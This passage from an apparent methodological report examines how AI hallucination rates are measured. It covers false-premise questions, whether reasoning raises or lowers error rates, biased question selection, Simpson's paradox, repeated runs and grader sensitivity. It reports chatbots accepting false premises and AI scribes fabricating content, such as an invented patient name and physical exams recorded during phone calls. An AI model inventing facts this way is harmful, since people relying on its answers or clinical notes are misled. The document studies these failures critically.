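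Suzgun and colleagues also put false premises into 100 English questions over four days. One article had reported an estimate by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked for the Heritage Foundation's estimate. A chatbot that chose 53% had found the right number but attributed it to the wrong organisation. The researchers added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". On ordinary questions the four chatbots in this test scored between 88% and 96%, but here they did much worse:

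| Chatbot | Correct option | Detected the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

The scores understate how useful some of these answers would be in conversation. Claude detected 78 false premises but chose only 46 correct options, so in at least 32 cases it detected the false premise and still chose a wrong option. A user who read the whole response would have had some warning. GPT-5 gave no such warning in the 64 cases where it accepted the false premise.

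Suzgun and colleagues did not repeat these questions without search, so the results do not show that search caused the errors. Xie and colleagues made that comparison with their own false-premise questions. Excluding Hermes3-3B, the models correctly declined 67.8% of those questions without search and 64.1% with it. If the news chatbots behaved similarly, search would explain only a small part of their failures.

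## Comparing systems with and without extended reasoning

With extended reasoning, a model writes more before it answers but gets no new documents. The extra writing can help it recall a fact or notice a mistake, but can also lead it away from a correct answer. When researchers switch reasoning on and off in a single model, the results are mixed, though in most tests the model makes fewer errors with reasoning on. In 2025 several researchers and many headline writers concluded that reasoning models hallucinate more than others, but most of the evidence came from comparing models with different training.

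### The claim that reasoning models hallucinate more

The claim became widespread in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published the system card for two new reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. On PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people, o3 had a hallucination rate of 33%, about twice that of the older o1, and o4-mini had a rate of 48%. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models store less knowledge. It said o3's result needed more research, but noted that o3 made more correct claims and more incorrect claims than o1.

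The percentages fit this explanation. If accuracy and the hallucination rate are both shares of all the questions, the remainder are questions that the model did not answer:

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Incorrect | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Not answered | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Incorrect, of those attempted | 25% | 36% | 57% |

For every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. The questions that o1 declined were probably harder than average, so o3 may have been just as reliable as o1 on the questions that both attempted. Checking this would require the individual answers. On SimpleQA, where o1 declined far fewer questions, the two models had similar error rates on the questions they attempted, 51% for o3 and 48% for o1.

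OpenAI's comparison of o1, o3 and o4-mini cannot show that reasoning raised the hallucination rate, because all three are reasoning models. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) also noted that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA, and he doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines.

Two papers from May 2025 did include models without reasoning. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models on three benchmarks and reported far more hallucination in the reasoning models. They blame reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Developers often reward only a correct final answer, so the model isn't penalised for false statements it makes before reaching that answer. But in four of the six pairs, the developers had trained the reasoning model to imitate reasoning written by another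 model, DeepSeek-R1. This method, called distillation, involves no reinforcement learning of the imitating model. One of the benchmarks asks the model to pick the correct answer from two candidates, so a "hallucination" there is a wrong choice, not an invented claim.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that the effect depended on the training method. They compared 12 reasoning models with versions that did not reason, including these five:

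| Training for reasoning | Models compared | Accuracy on SimpleQA | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% to 28.5% | 76.8% to 79.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% to 1.8% | 45.4% to 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% to 5.9% | 64.1% to 58.5% |
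| Worked examples only | Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version | 7.2% to 3.9% | 63.2% to 47.2% |
| Worked examples only | Llama-3.3-70B and its distilled version | 21.9% to 16.9% | 74.1% to 75.2% |

All four models trained with both reinforcement learning and worked examples were more accurate on both tests. The three trained with only reinforcement learning were less accurate on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and the five trained with only worked examples were less accurate on average.

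Both teams tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Li and Ng report more hallucination after reasoning training, while Yao and colleagues found higher accuracy. Both results could be right, because the questions differed and because accuracy does not distinguish a false answer from an abstention. Some of the lost accuracy in the table may not be hallucination, since Yao and colleagues found that models with only reinforcement learning tended to get stuck in loops or give answers that did not match their own reasoning.

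The paired models also differ in ways other than whether they reason. DeepSeek developed R1 from an unfinished version of V3. That version was too expensive for Yao and colleagues to run, so they compared R1 with the finished V3, after DeepSeek had given each model separate further training.

### Training, switching and budget

A claim about "reasoning" can refer to training a model to reason, switching its reasoning on, or enlarging its reasoning budget. Training changes the model's parameters, so it can alter which facts the model can recall and how readily it answers, even with reasoning off. Switching reasoning on changes how the trained model handles a question without changing its parameters. A comparison of budgets keeps reasoning on in both arms and lets the model reason for longer in one. Developers need the effect of training to choose a training method, and users need the other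 two effects to choose settings.

Comparisons between products usually mix these effects. In the legal trial, for example, o1-preview differed from the model behind Vincent in its training as well as in its reasoning. Comparisons of OpenAI's recent models have the same problem. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's measured hallucination rate fell from 12.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes changes to the pretraining data and to the grading during reinforcement learning, so the fall could be due entirely to better training. To measure the effect of reasoning effort, a researcher would have to test Astra at each effort setting on the same prompts.

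### Different budgets in HalluWorld

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, ran such a test on OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They count an answer as a hallucination if it is false in a simulated world. Software tracks that world, so it can grade the answers without a human or AI judge.

In one of their three tests, the model reads about rooms laid out on a grid and answers questions about what they contain, what has changed and what would happen next. The last type, which Liu and colleagues call causal, includes predicting whether a gate will lock again when a key is removed from a pressure plate, or which tiles a flood will have covered after a few steps. The hallucination rates were:

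| Reasoning budget | GPT-5.5, all questions | GPT-5.5, causal | Sonnet 4.6, all questions | Sonnet 4.6, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 24.5% | 7.2% | 19.7% |
| Low | 5.0% | 25.9% | 8.1% | 25.0% |
| Medium | 5.0% | 25.3% | 7.7% | 24.0% |
| High | 4.8% | 24.7% | 8.0% | 25.9% |
| Maximum | not tested | not tested | 8.1% | 27.1% |

Reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-5.5's hallucination rate. Sonnet's rate rose by 0.9 points overall and by 7.4 points on causal questions. Of that 7.4-point increase, 5.3 points came from switching reasoning on at the lowest budget and 2.1 points from raising the budget to the maximum, though the rate did not rise at every step.

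Liu and colleagues suggest that predicting future events gives a reasoning model more opportunities to invent intermediate steps. Their other two tests do not fit this explanation well. One asks about chess positions, and the other about long records of commands typed into a Linux computer. Here are the overall rates for all three tests, with reasoning off and at a medium budget:

| Test | GPT-5.5, off | GPT-5.5, on | Sonnet 4.6, off | Sonnet 4.6, on |
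|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Chess | 48.3% | 0.3% | 39.7% | 19.8% |
| Linux records | 13.6% | 5.9% | 20.8% | 17.8% |

The chess test also has causal questions, such as whether a move would leave a king in check. Reasoning reduced GPT-5.5's error rate on these from 43% to 1%, and Sonnet's from 49% to 44%. Reasoning therefore does not seem to make models worse at prediction in general, so something more specific to the grid questions must explain Sonnet's result there.

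The gains in the chess and Linux tests may be exaggerated. By default, Liu and colleagues allowed 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) for an answer and another 16,000 for reasoning. A model can work through a problem in its answer even with reasoning off, but not in so little space. The researchers acknowledge that this limit makes the gap between reasoning and standard models in the Linux test an upper bound.

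They also suspect that reasoning interferes with abstention. When the Linux records did not contain the answer, GPT-5.5 correctly said so 80.8% of the time with reasoning off, 76.9% with a medium reasoning budget and 84.3% with a high one. There were only about 105 such questions, so each budget's result differs from the result with reasoning off by about four questions, which could easily be chance.

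### Questions about things that do not exist

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested abstention on a much larger scale. They created more than 60,000 plausible names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any name that appeared in a text collection of more than 2 trillion tokens. They then asked each model whether the thing existed, what it meant, when it originated or where it was found. The correct response is to decline or say that no such thing exists, so the hallucination rate is the share of questions on which the model does neither.

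Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models hallucinated more than ordinary models. Averaged over the four types of question and two samples of names, the rate was 47% for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, and 49% with low reasoning effort and 36% with medium effort for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Five of the six ordinary models in the main comparison had rates between 8% and 35%, and the sixth, Google's Gemma 3, had a rate of 71%. The ordinary models differed from each other more than they differed from the reasoning models, so developers' other choices also matter a lot.

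The comparison within GPT-OSS-20B is better controlled. Its hallucination rate was lower with more reasoning for all four types of question in both samples. The model also reasons at the low setting, so this comparison tests only the effect of changing the reasoning budget.

The whole improvement could come from leaving out unfinished runs. Jung and Gonen counted only the runs that produced a final answer, and at medium effort the model often reached its token limit before answering. Suppose every run finished at low effort, but 20 out of 100 did not finish at medium effort. The 80 finished runs would contain about 29 hallucinations. If the other 20 would all have ended in hallucinations, the total would be 49 out of 100, the same as at low effort. Reporting unfinished runs as a separate outcome, with the same questions at both effort levels, would show how much the excluded runs could change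 the result.

The measure also misses some false statements. Jung and Gonen checked 64 responses in which a model declined to answer and found hallucinations about related topics in 11 of them. For example, a model might say that it does not know a certain festival and then describe a similar one that does not exist either.

### Corrected and spoiled answers

An overall rate can stay the same while many individual answers change. A paired transition table shows these changes by sorting questions according to the result in each arm. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, made such a table for TriviaQA with five sizes of Qwen3. To switch reasoning off, they put an empty reasoning section into the prompt, so that the model went straight to its answer. The parameters were the same in both arms.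 Sizes are in billions of parameters:

| Size | Wrong in both | Corrected by reasoning | Spoiled by reasoning | Right in both | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 63.0% | 12.3% | 5.4% | 19.3% | 6.9 points |
| 4 | 48.1% | 12.2% | 5.8% | 34.0% | 6.3 points |
| 8 | 36.1% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 44.7% | 4.2 points |
| 14 | 30.4% | 10.5% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 3.7 points |
| 32 | 28.6% | 10.2% | 6.3% | 54.9% | 4.0 points |

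Reasoning corrected more answers than it spoiled at every size. For the largest model, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 65.1%. Yao and colleagues tested the same model on TriviaQA and found almost exactly the same change, from 61.1% to 65.1%. (Both teams used Qwen3-32B as the grader, so they may also share its grading errors.)

The model with 8 billion parameters answered 7.5% of all the questions correctly without reasoning but not with it. These were about one in seven of the questions it had answered correctly without reasoning. Wang and colleagues call these cases thinking-induced hallucinations. They found that the reasoning in them often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure", and concluded that the model knew the fact but became less stable as it reasoned. The phrases would be stronger evidence for this if they were rarer in reasoning that corrected a wrong answer.

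Li and Ng's error analysis has a similar limitation. They read 200 cases in which DeepSeek-V3 was right and DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to false reasoning steps. They did not examine the cases in which R1 was right and V3 was wrong, so their analysis cannot show whether reasoning did more harm than good.

Suppose that reasoning corrects 80 of 1,000 answers and spoils 50. If the model gets another 600 right in both arms, its accuracy rises from 65% to 68%. McNemar's test estimates how easily chance could produce such a change. It ignores the questions with the same result in both arms and compares the two kinds of change:

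(80 − 50)² / (80 + 50) = 900/130 = 6.9

A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level, and 6.9 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.009. The net gain of 30 answers is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the model also got 50 questions wrong with reasoning that it had answered correctly without it.

Reasoning did not necessarily cause all 50 of the spoiled answers. If the model chooses its words partly at random, some answers will change even when the researcher runs the same setting twice. Suppose that a second run without reasoning turns 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right. Reasoning would then have spoiled about 20 more answers than repetition alone and corrected about 50 more, so the net gain would still be 30.

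The table can also hide an increase in hallucination, because it counts both abstentions and false answers as wrong. Suppose that without reasoning, the model in the example gives 650 correct answers and 250 false ones, and declines 100 questions. With reasoning, it gives 680 correct answers and 300 false ones, and declines 20. Accuracy rises by 3 percentage points, but the share of questions answered falsely rises by 5. To detect this, researchers need a table that separates correct, false and declined answers in each arm.

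### A test for a trade-off

The strongest version of the 2025 claim is that better reasoning comes at the cost of factual reliability. Yu and colleagues turned it into a precise test, which they call the matched joint adverse-effect test. A study has to make a matched comparison of one intervention and measure the change in reasoning ability, ΔR, and the change in factual reliability, ΔF. A higher score is better on both measures. The trade-off is present if

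ΔR > δR and ΔF < −δF,

where δR and δF are the smallest gain and the smallest loss that matter. The researcher chooses both margins before the evaluation.

Suppose the margins are 2 points for reasoning and 1 point for factual reliability. A setting that raises a model's mathematics score by 10 points and lowers its factual accuracy by 3 points meets both conditions. To allow for chance, the joint confidence region for the two changes must lie entirely beyond both margins. If the data were compatible with a factual loss of only half a point, the study would not have established the trade-off.

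None of the 58 sources that Yu and colleagues reviewed passed this test, even without the requirements for preset margins and statistical uncertainty. The sources usually failed because of their design. Comparisons of training methods changed the data, the rewards and the method together. Some researchers compared reasoning settings without separately measuring reasoning ability, and assumed that a model that wrote more was reasoning better.

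HalluWorld would not pass either, although Sonnet improved at chess and got worse on the grid. Almost all of the increase in grid errors came from the causal questions, which test reasoning about an imaginary place. It would be arbitrary to count that increase as a loss of factual knowledge while counting the chess improvement as a gain in reasoning.

The trade-off therefore remains unresolved. Few of the studies could have detected it, so the lack of a finding is weak evidence against it. As with the legal tools, showing that there is no harm takes a large sample. If reasoning changes 13% of the results, as in the example above, and has no net effect, a study needs about 8,000 questions for an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of more than 1 percentage point in factual accuracy (in a one-sided test at the 5% level), which is more than the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA.

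The result would also depend on whether researchers measure factual reliability by accuracy or by the share of false answers, since both can rise at once. Yu and colleagues warn that changes in how often a model attempts an answer can make its hallucination rate rise and fall as its reasoning budget grows.

If there is a trade-off, better training may remove it. Li and Ng gave a model extra reward for each factually supported reasoning step, and report that it improved at mathematics and hallucinated less. Wang and colleagues trained models on a mixture of answers with and without reasoning, so that reasoning earned less reward when the direct answer was better. They report better factual accuracy with no loss of general reasoning ability.

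There is also direct evidence that reasoning can help a model recall facts. In the TriviaQA comparison, each Qwen3 model corrected 10% to 12% of its answers without consulting new documents. Many trivia questions need little calculation, so the model had most likely learned the fact but could not produce it immediately. Jung and Gonen cite a similar result by Gekhman and colleagues, who argue that the reasoning text leads the model towards related knowledge and gives it more computation before it answers.

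According to Yu and colleagues, the same study found that answers were less accurate when the reasoning contained a false fact. The false fact may have caused the wrong answer, or it may just be a sign of a hard question. To separate these explanations, Yu and colleagues propose putting supported, unsupported and refuted statements into the reasoning, varying whether the model gets an independent check, and measuring how often the model then uses each statement.

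## Choosing test questions: difficulty, selection and repeated runs

The choice of questions can change a model's hallucination rate more than search or reasoning does. Fan and colleagues note that models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family can have a rate of about 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers on well-documented topics. On their benchmark, HalluHard, models in the same family averaged between 65% and 85% without web search. The grading rules and the instruction to cite sources explain some of this gap, but Fan and colleagues also chose harder topics.

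### Kinds of hard question

A question can be hard because it takes several steps. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same questions every day in the summer of 2026 and published the results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. One question was how many migrants had reached the UK by small boat in the first half of the year. On 4 August Gemini took a running total of 14,526, subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals and answered 12,210, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The subtraction was correct, but the total included arrivals on 1 August, so the answer was too high.

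Other questions take only one step but concern a rare topic. For example, Fan and colleagues asked for the dimensions of Abir Karmakar's artwork "Surface 6". An ambiguous question has more than one right answer. Some of Full Fact's questions were about rules that differ between the four nations of the UK, and several chatbots gave one nation's rule as if it applied everywhere. A question about the height of Mount Everbriar has a false premise, because the mountain does not exist. Xie and colleagues included some questions about the future, which cannot be answered yet.

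The mix of questions in a test helps determine which model has the lower hallucination rate. A model that always gives its best guess has an advantage on questions that have answers, while one that readily declines has an advantage on questions that are unanswerable or rest on false premises.

Even a narrow choice within one field can reverse a result. HalluHard's programming questions cover four languages, and GPT-5 had these hallucination rates with and without reasoning:

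| | Python | R | Scala | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.7% | 47.3% | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 34.7% | 40.0% | 41.3% | 48.7% |

A researcher who tested only Python would have concluded that reasoning made hallucinations more common, but in the other three languages hallucinations were less common with reasoning. The difference in Python was 9 answers out of 150, so it may be due to chance. Almost every model did best on Python, and Fan and colleagues suggest this is because the other languages are rarer in training data.

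### Obscure topics and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also ran a separate experiment with 350 short questions to find out when models guess and when they decline. For artworks and research papers, they used the same question templates for real but obscure items and for items they had invented. The obscure items included works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The invented items included "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte.

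The models were more likely to decline when the item was invented and to guess when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title has left no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure one often has. The model may have learned about the artist but not the painting's size, and a guess has some chance of being right. GPT-5.2 declined more often with reasoning on, particularly on the obscure items.

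If this explanation is correct, a test made up entirely of invented topics will underestimate how often a model guesses about obscure real ones. But the PhantomBench results showed that models do not reliably decline invented topics either, perhaps because the benchmark's recombined names seemed familiar.

What counts as obscure also depends on the model. A paper with six citations may appear in full in one model's training data and not at all in another's. Citation counts are a reasonable substitute for knowing how often a paper appears in the training data, but a researcher who wants to measure the effect of rarity should use several citation levels instead of two. The main HalluHard benchmark draws half its research questions from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000, so its overall hallucination rate for research questions is an average over two very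 different groups.

### Questions chosen because a model failed

Some researchers make a test harder by trying out questions on a model and keeping the ones it gets wrong. The resulting test overstates that model's ordinary hallucination rate and can favour other models in a comparison.

Suppose models X and Y each get 20% of 1,000 questions wrong. X always fails 100 of the questions because it does not know the answers, and it has a one-in-nine chance of failing each of the other 900. In a single run, X fails about 200 questions, and a researcher keeps those as the test.

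X has an error rate of 100% on the answers from that run. If X takes the test again, it will fail the 100 questions it can never answer and about 11 of the others, for a rate of 56%. If Y's errors are unrelated to X's, Y will still have a rate of 20%. Running X again removes the effect of its chance errors in the first run, but the test still contains every question that X can never answer. In practice, models are trained on similar texts and share many weaknesses, so Y's rate would rise too, though probably by less.

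Using several models to select questions spreads this bias among them. Liu and colleagues defined a hard subset of HalluWorld's grid test as the 12 settings in which at least five models had hallucination rates of 20% or more. Each setting combines a type of question with a way of describing the grid in text. This rule excludes any setting that is hard for only one or two models, so a model with unusual weaknesses will look better than it should. The subset is also harder for some models than for others, since OpenAI's o3 made no errors in two of the 12 settings.

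GPT-5.5's rate with reasoning was 5.0% on the whole grid test and 17.1% on the hard subset. Reasoning appeared to raise Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate slightly on the whole test (7.7%, against 7.2% without) but lower it on the hard subset (17.9%, against 20.0%).

The choice of topic can have a similar effect even if nobody looks at a model's answers first. In a trial published in August 2026, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors over five months when chatbots assessed false claims that were already circulating. Errors about such claims can do a lot of harm, but most people's questions are about other things.

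Researchers can avoid selecting against a model by choosing questions by a property of the topic, such as a paper's citation count. If they need to select questions that models get wrong, they can use models that will not appear in the final comparison. They should also report results on a random sample of the original questions, so readers can see how much the selection raised the hallucination rates.

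### Vectara's harder documents

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software, runs a public leaderboard on how faithfully models summarise documents. Each model summarises the same articles, and Vectara's detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5.

By late 2025 the best models had similar scores near the top of Vectara's test. Vectara replaced its 1,000 short articles with 7,731 new ones of up to 32,000 tokens, or about 24,000 words. It classed 3,792 as low complexity, including a magazine-style account of panic attacks, and 3,939 as high complexity, including a page from a processor's reference manual.

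The new rates were much higher. The lowest was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 10% and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. The models had not become less reliable. Vectara had changed the articles and also rewritten the prompt, which now limits a summary to 20% of the article's length. The detection model seems to have changed as well. A copy of the old leaderboard's documentation on Ecosyste.ms names HHEM-2.1, while DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard* names HHEM-2.3 for the new one.

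The articles probably account for much of the rise. The new leaderboard uses the same prompt and grader for every article, and hallucination rates were consistently higher for complex articles than for simple ones. Rates also tended to be higher for longer articles, but this does not prove that models read long documents less accurately, because longer summaries have more room for errors. A 20,000-word article allows a 4,000-word summary, while a 500-word article allows only 100 words.

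Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate, so a model could lower its rate by refusing to summarise difficult articles. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that summarised at least 95%.

The leaderboard was last updated in May 2026, according to DEV.co. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* lists several models missing from that month's results, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. Its current rates are also not comparable with those from before the change.

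### Simpson's paradox

All the models on Vectara's leaderboard receive the same articles. In ordinary use, an uneven mix of tasks can make equally accurate tools look different, as in the opening section's example, and can even give the better tool the higher error rate. Suppose that tool A gets mostly hard tasks and tool B mostly easy ones:

| Expected errors | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 24 of 80 (30%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
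| Easy tasks | 1 of 20 (5%) | 6.4 of 80 (8%) |
| All tasks | 25 of 100 (25%) | 13.4 of 100 (13.4%) |

A does better than B on both hard and easy tasks, yet its overall error rate is nearly twice as high. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because each overall rate is a weighted average, and hard tasks have a weight of 80% for A but only 20% for B.

Some AI products automatically send hard questions to a reasoning mode and answer the rest without it. If A is the reasoning mode and B is the ordinary mode, the error rate in the company's records will be nearly twice as high with reasoning, even though reasoning reduces errors on both kinds of question. The same thing happens when users choose the reasoning mode for problems that look difficult. People may also give their longest tasks to the most capable AI agents, which would make those agents look less reliable.

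One remedy is to stratify, which means comparing the tools separately on hard and easy tasks, then averaging the results using the same weights for both tools. If hard and easy tasks are weighted equally, A has an error rate of 17.5% and B has 21.5%. The researcher has to label the difficulty of each task without looking at the answers, because labels based on which answers were wrong would depend on the error rates being compared. Two difficulty levels may be too few. If the product sends the hardest questions in the hard group to the reasoning mode, some of the imbalance will remain within that group.

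Pairing removes the imbalance by giving every question to both tools. If both tools answered all 200 questions in the example, A would make 35 errors and B would make 43. Pairing works well for saved questions but less well for live conversations, where the user's next message depends on the previous answer.

In a live product, the company can pick the mode at random for a small share of conversations, overriding the automatic choice. This also balances differences in difficulty that nobody has labelled. But it costs money and some users will get worse answers, so companies may prefer to pair saved questions first.

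### Asking the same question again

Full Fact put 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Most answers were accurate, but some changed from day to day. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. The Market Research Society (2025) got worse results when it repeatedly asked chatbots a question about UK statistics: "few were right and none were repeatedly right".

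A single run can misrepresent how a model handles a question. Answers may vary because the model chooses its words partly at random, because a search returns different pages, or because the company has updated the model. Running the same question several times on one day, and again on later days, helps to separate random variation from changes over time. The answer key also needs dates, since an answer to "Who is the prime minister?" that was correct in June could be wrong in August.

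Repeated answers contain less information than the same number of answers to different questions. If there are m runs of each question and the correlation between the results of two runs is ρ, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. The correlation between runs on the same question is 1 if a model always repeats its result, and 0 if a failure on one run doesn't change the chance of failure on the next. Suppose a researcher runs 200 questions five times each, with a correlation of 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 1,000 answers are as informative as about 294 independent ones. If the error rate is 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.6 points, compared with 2.5 points for 1,000 independent answers.

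Repeating the same questions soon adds little precision to an estimate of the overall error rate. With this correlation, 200 questions could never be worth more than 333 independent answers, however many times they were run. Full Fact's ten weeks of testing produced up to 1,540 answers per chatbot, but with a correlation of 0.6 these would be worth only about 36 independent answers, which is too few to estimate an overall error rate well. However, Full Fact also wanted to measure consistency, which requires repeated runs.

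Consistency is worth reporting separately from the error rate because two models with the same error rate can behave differently. One might always fail the same 20% of questions, while another fails each question at random one time in five. Repeating a question would often expose the second model's errors but not the first's. Over five runs, the first model would answer 80% of the questions correctly in all five runs, and the second only about 33%.

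Clustering also occurs without repeated questions. HalluHard's figures for law are based on up to 1,500 claims per model, which Fan and colleagues call a statistically meaningful number, but those claims come from only 100 conversations. If the correlation between claims in the same conversation were 0.2, 1,500 claims would give only as much precision as about 395 independent ones.

A check by Fan and colleagues gives some idea of the resulting noise. They tested GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at three levels of randomness in its choice of words. Its hallucination rate on the law questions was 67.7% at the lowest level, 64.6% at the middle one and 69.4% at the highest, with no consistent trend. The middle and highest levels differ by 4.8 points. A gap that large between two identical arms would arise by chance about once in 200 comparisons with 1,500 independent claims in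 each arm, and about once in seven with 395.

### From hard questions to ordinary use

Good models that can search the web now score too high on SimpleQA for it to distinguish between them. GPT-5 with reasoning and search answers 95.1% of its questions correctly, and about 3% of the benchmark's own answers may be wrong. Harder questions can separate these models, but a model's error rate on them does not predict its error rate in ordinary use. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* contrasted results from the HalluHard benchmark with a claim by Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that language models no longer hallucinate. The results refute Huang's claim, but the article also says that the best model gives incorrect information in "nearly a third of all cases", which is true only of HalluHard's questions.

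To estimate a model's error rate in ordinary use, a researcher needs to know how common each kind of question is. Suppose that 5% of users' questions are hard, and that a model errs on 30% of those and 2% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2%, or 3.4%. Halving the rate on hard questions would reduce the overall rate by only 0.75 percentage points, although it would matter a great deal to the people who ask them.

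The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested 11 models with more than 22,000 prompts asking everyday questions about public services. Answer quality varied widely, with "long tails" of poor answers, and it varied most on specialised or less common queries, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. A good average can therefore hide poor answers for people in unusual circumstances.

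Even the ranking of models may change from one test to another. Gemini 3 Pro had an average hallucination rate of 62% on HalluHard, compared with 76% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but DeepSeek-V3.2 was among the best models on Vectara's new leaderboard, well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Without web search, HalluHard mainly tests what a model remembers, while Vectara tests whether it keeps to a document it has just read. A company that wants to summarise contracts would learn more from Vectara's test.

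Developers can measure hallucination rates in ordinary use more directly by giving different models the same sample of real prompts. OpenAI came close to this when it tested GPT-5 on typical ChatGPT prompts. The reasoning version's share of false claims was 65% lower than o3's. The error rates given earlier for the two models on SimpleQA without web access imply a reduction of at most about 22%. The two tests use different units, which may explain part of the difference, but a buyer who relied on SimpleQA alone could have underestimated the improvement in ordinary conversations.

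## How graders change the measured rate

Changing the grader can change the measured hallucination rate even when the model, questions and answers stay the same. In one sample of AI-written medical notes, the same grading model found errors in 28% with one instruction and 97% with another.

Grading takes up to four steps. In one of the consultations behind those notes, the doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol four times a day, but the AI-written note gave half that dose. A grader first has to suspect that the line is wrong, then check the transcript for evidence, and then decide whether the discrepancy is clear and serious enough to count. If a second grader disagrees, a rule or a third grader has to decide.

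Graders who put in too little effort usually lower the measured hallucination rate because they miss errors, but they can also raise it if they stop searching too early and mark a true claim as unsupported.

### The same notes under different instructions

The notes come from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial AI scribes. The researchers ran 142 consultations through the scribes, mostly in August 2026, and obtained 565 notes. Doctors had recorded some consultations with actors, and others were simulated or written for the audit, so no real patients took part.

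Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times, eleven times for a particular type of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each of these with the full note and transcript. Both were instructed to reject a candidate if they could reasonably defend the note or were unsure. When they disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided.

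The models upheld 618 candidates, and 177 of the notes (31.3%) contained at least one. One note gave the patient's name as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug, because the real name was inaudible. Other notes reported physical examinations during telephone calls. The 31.3% also includes omissions, which made up 23% of the upheld candidates, so it is not a hallucination rate. The scribes also had no patient records, which in a clinic might have supplied the missing names and dates. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes to 24.8%.

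To measure the effect of the instruction, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review a sample of 115 notes with 1,295 candidates again, changing only the instruction and its closing question. The new, inclusive instruction told the model to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor or arguable.

| Grader and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld |
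|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, sceptical | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, sceptical | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and the tiebreak, sceptical | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, inclusive | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the inclusive instruction, Claude upheld 902 candidates that it had previously rejected and still upheld all those it had upheld before. Some of the additional candidates concerned untidiness, such as text under the wrong heading, but others concerned fabricated content. In every category with at least 20 sampled candidates, the three-model panel upheld at most 31% of them and the inclusive review upheld at least 63%.

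The choice of grading model had a smaller effect, but it still doubled the share of notes found to have an error. If a hospital had Claude check one scribe's notes and GPT-5.5 check another's, it could easily conclude that the second scribe made errors twice as often, even if both were equally accurate.

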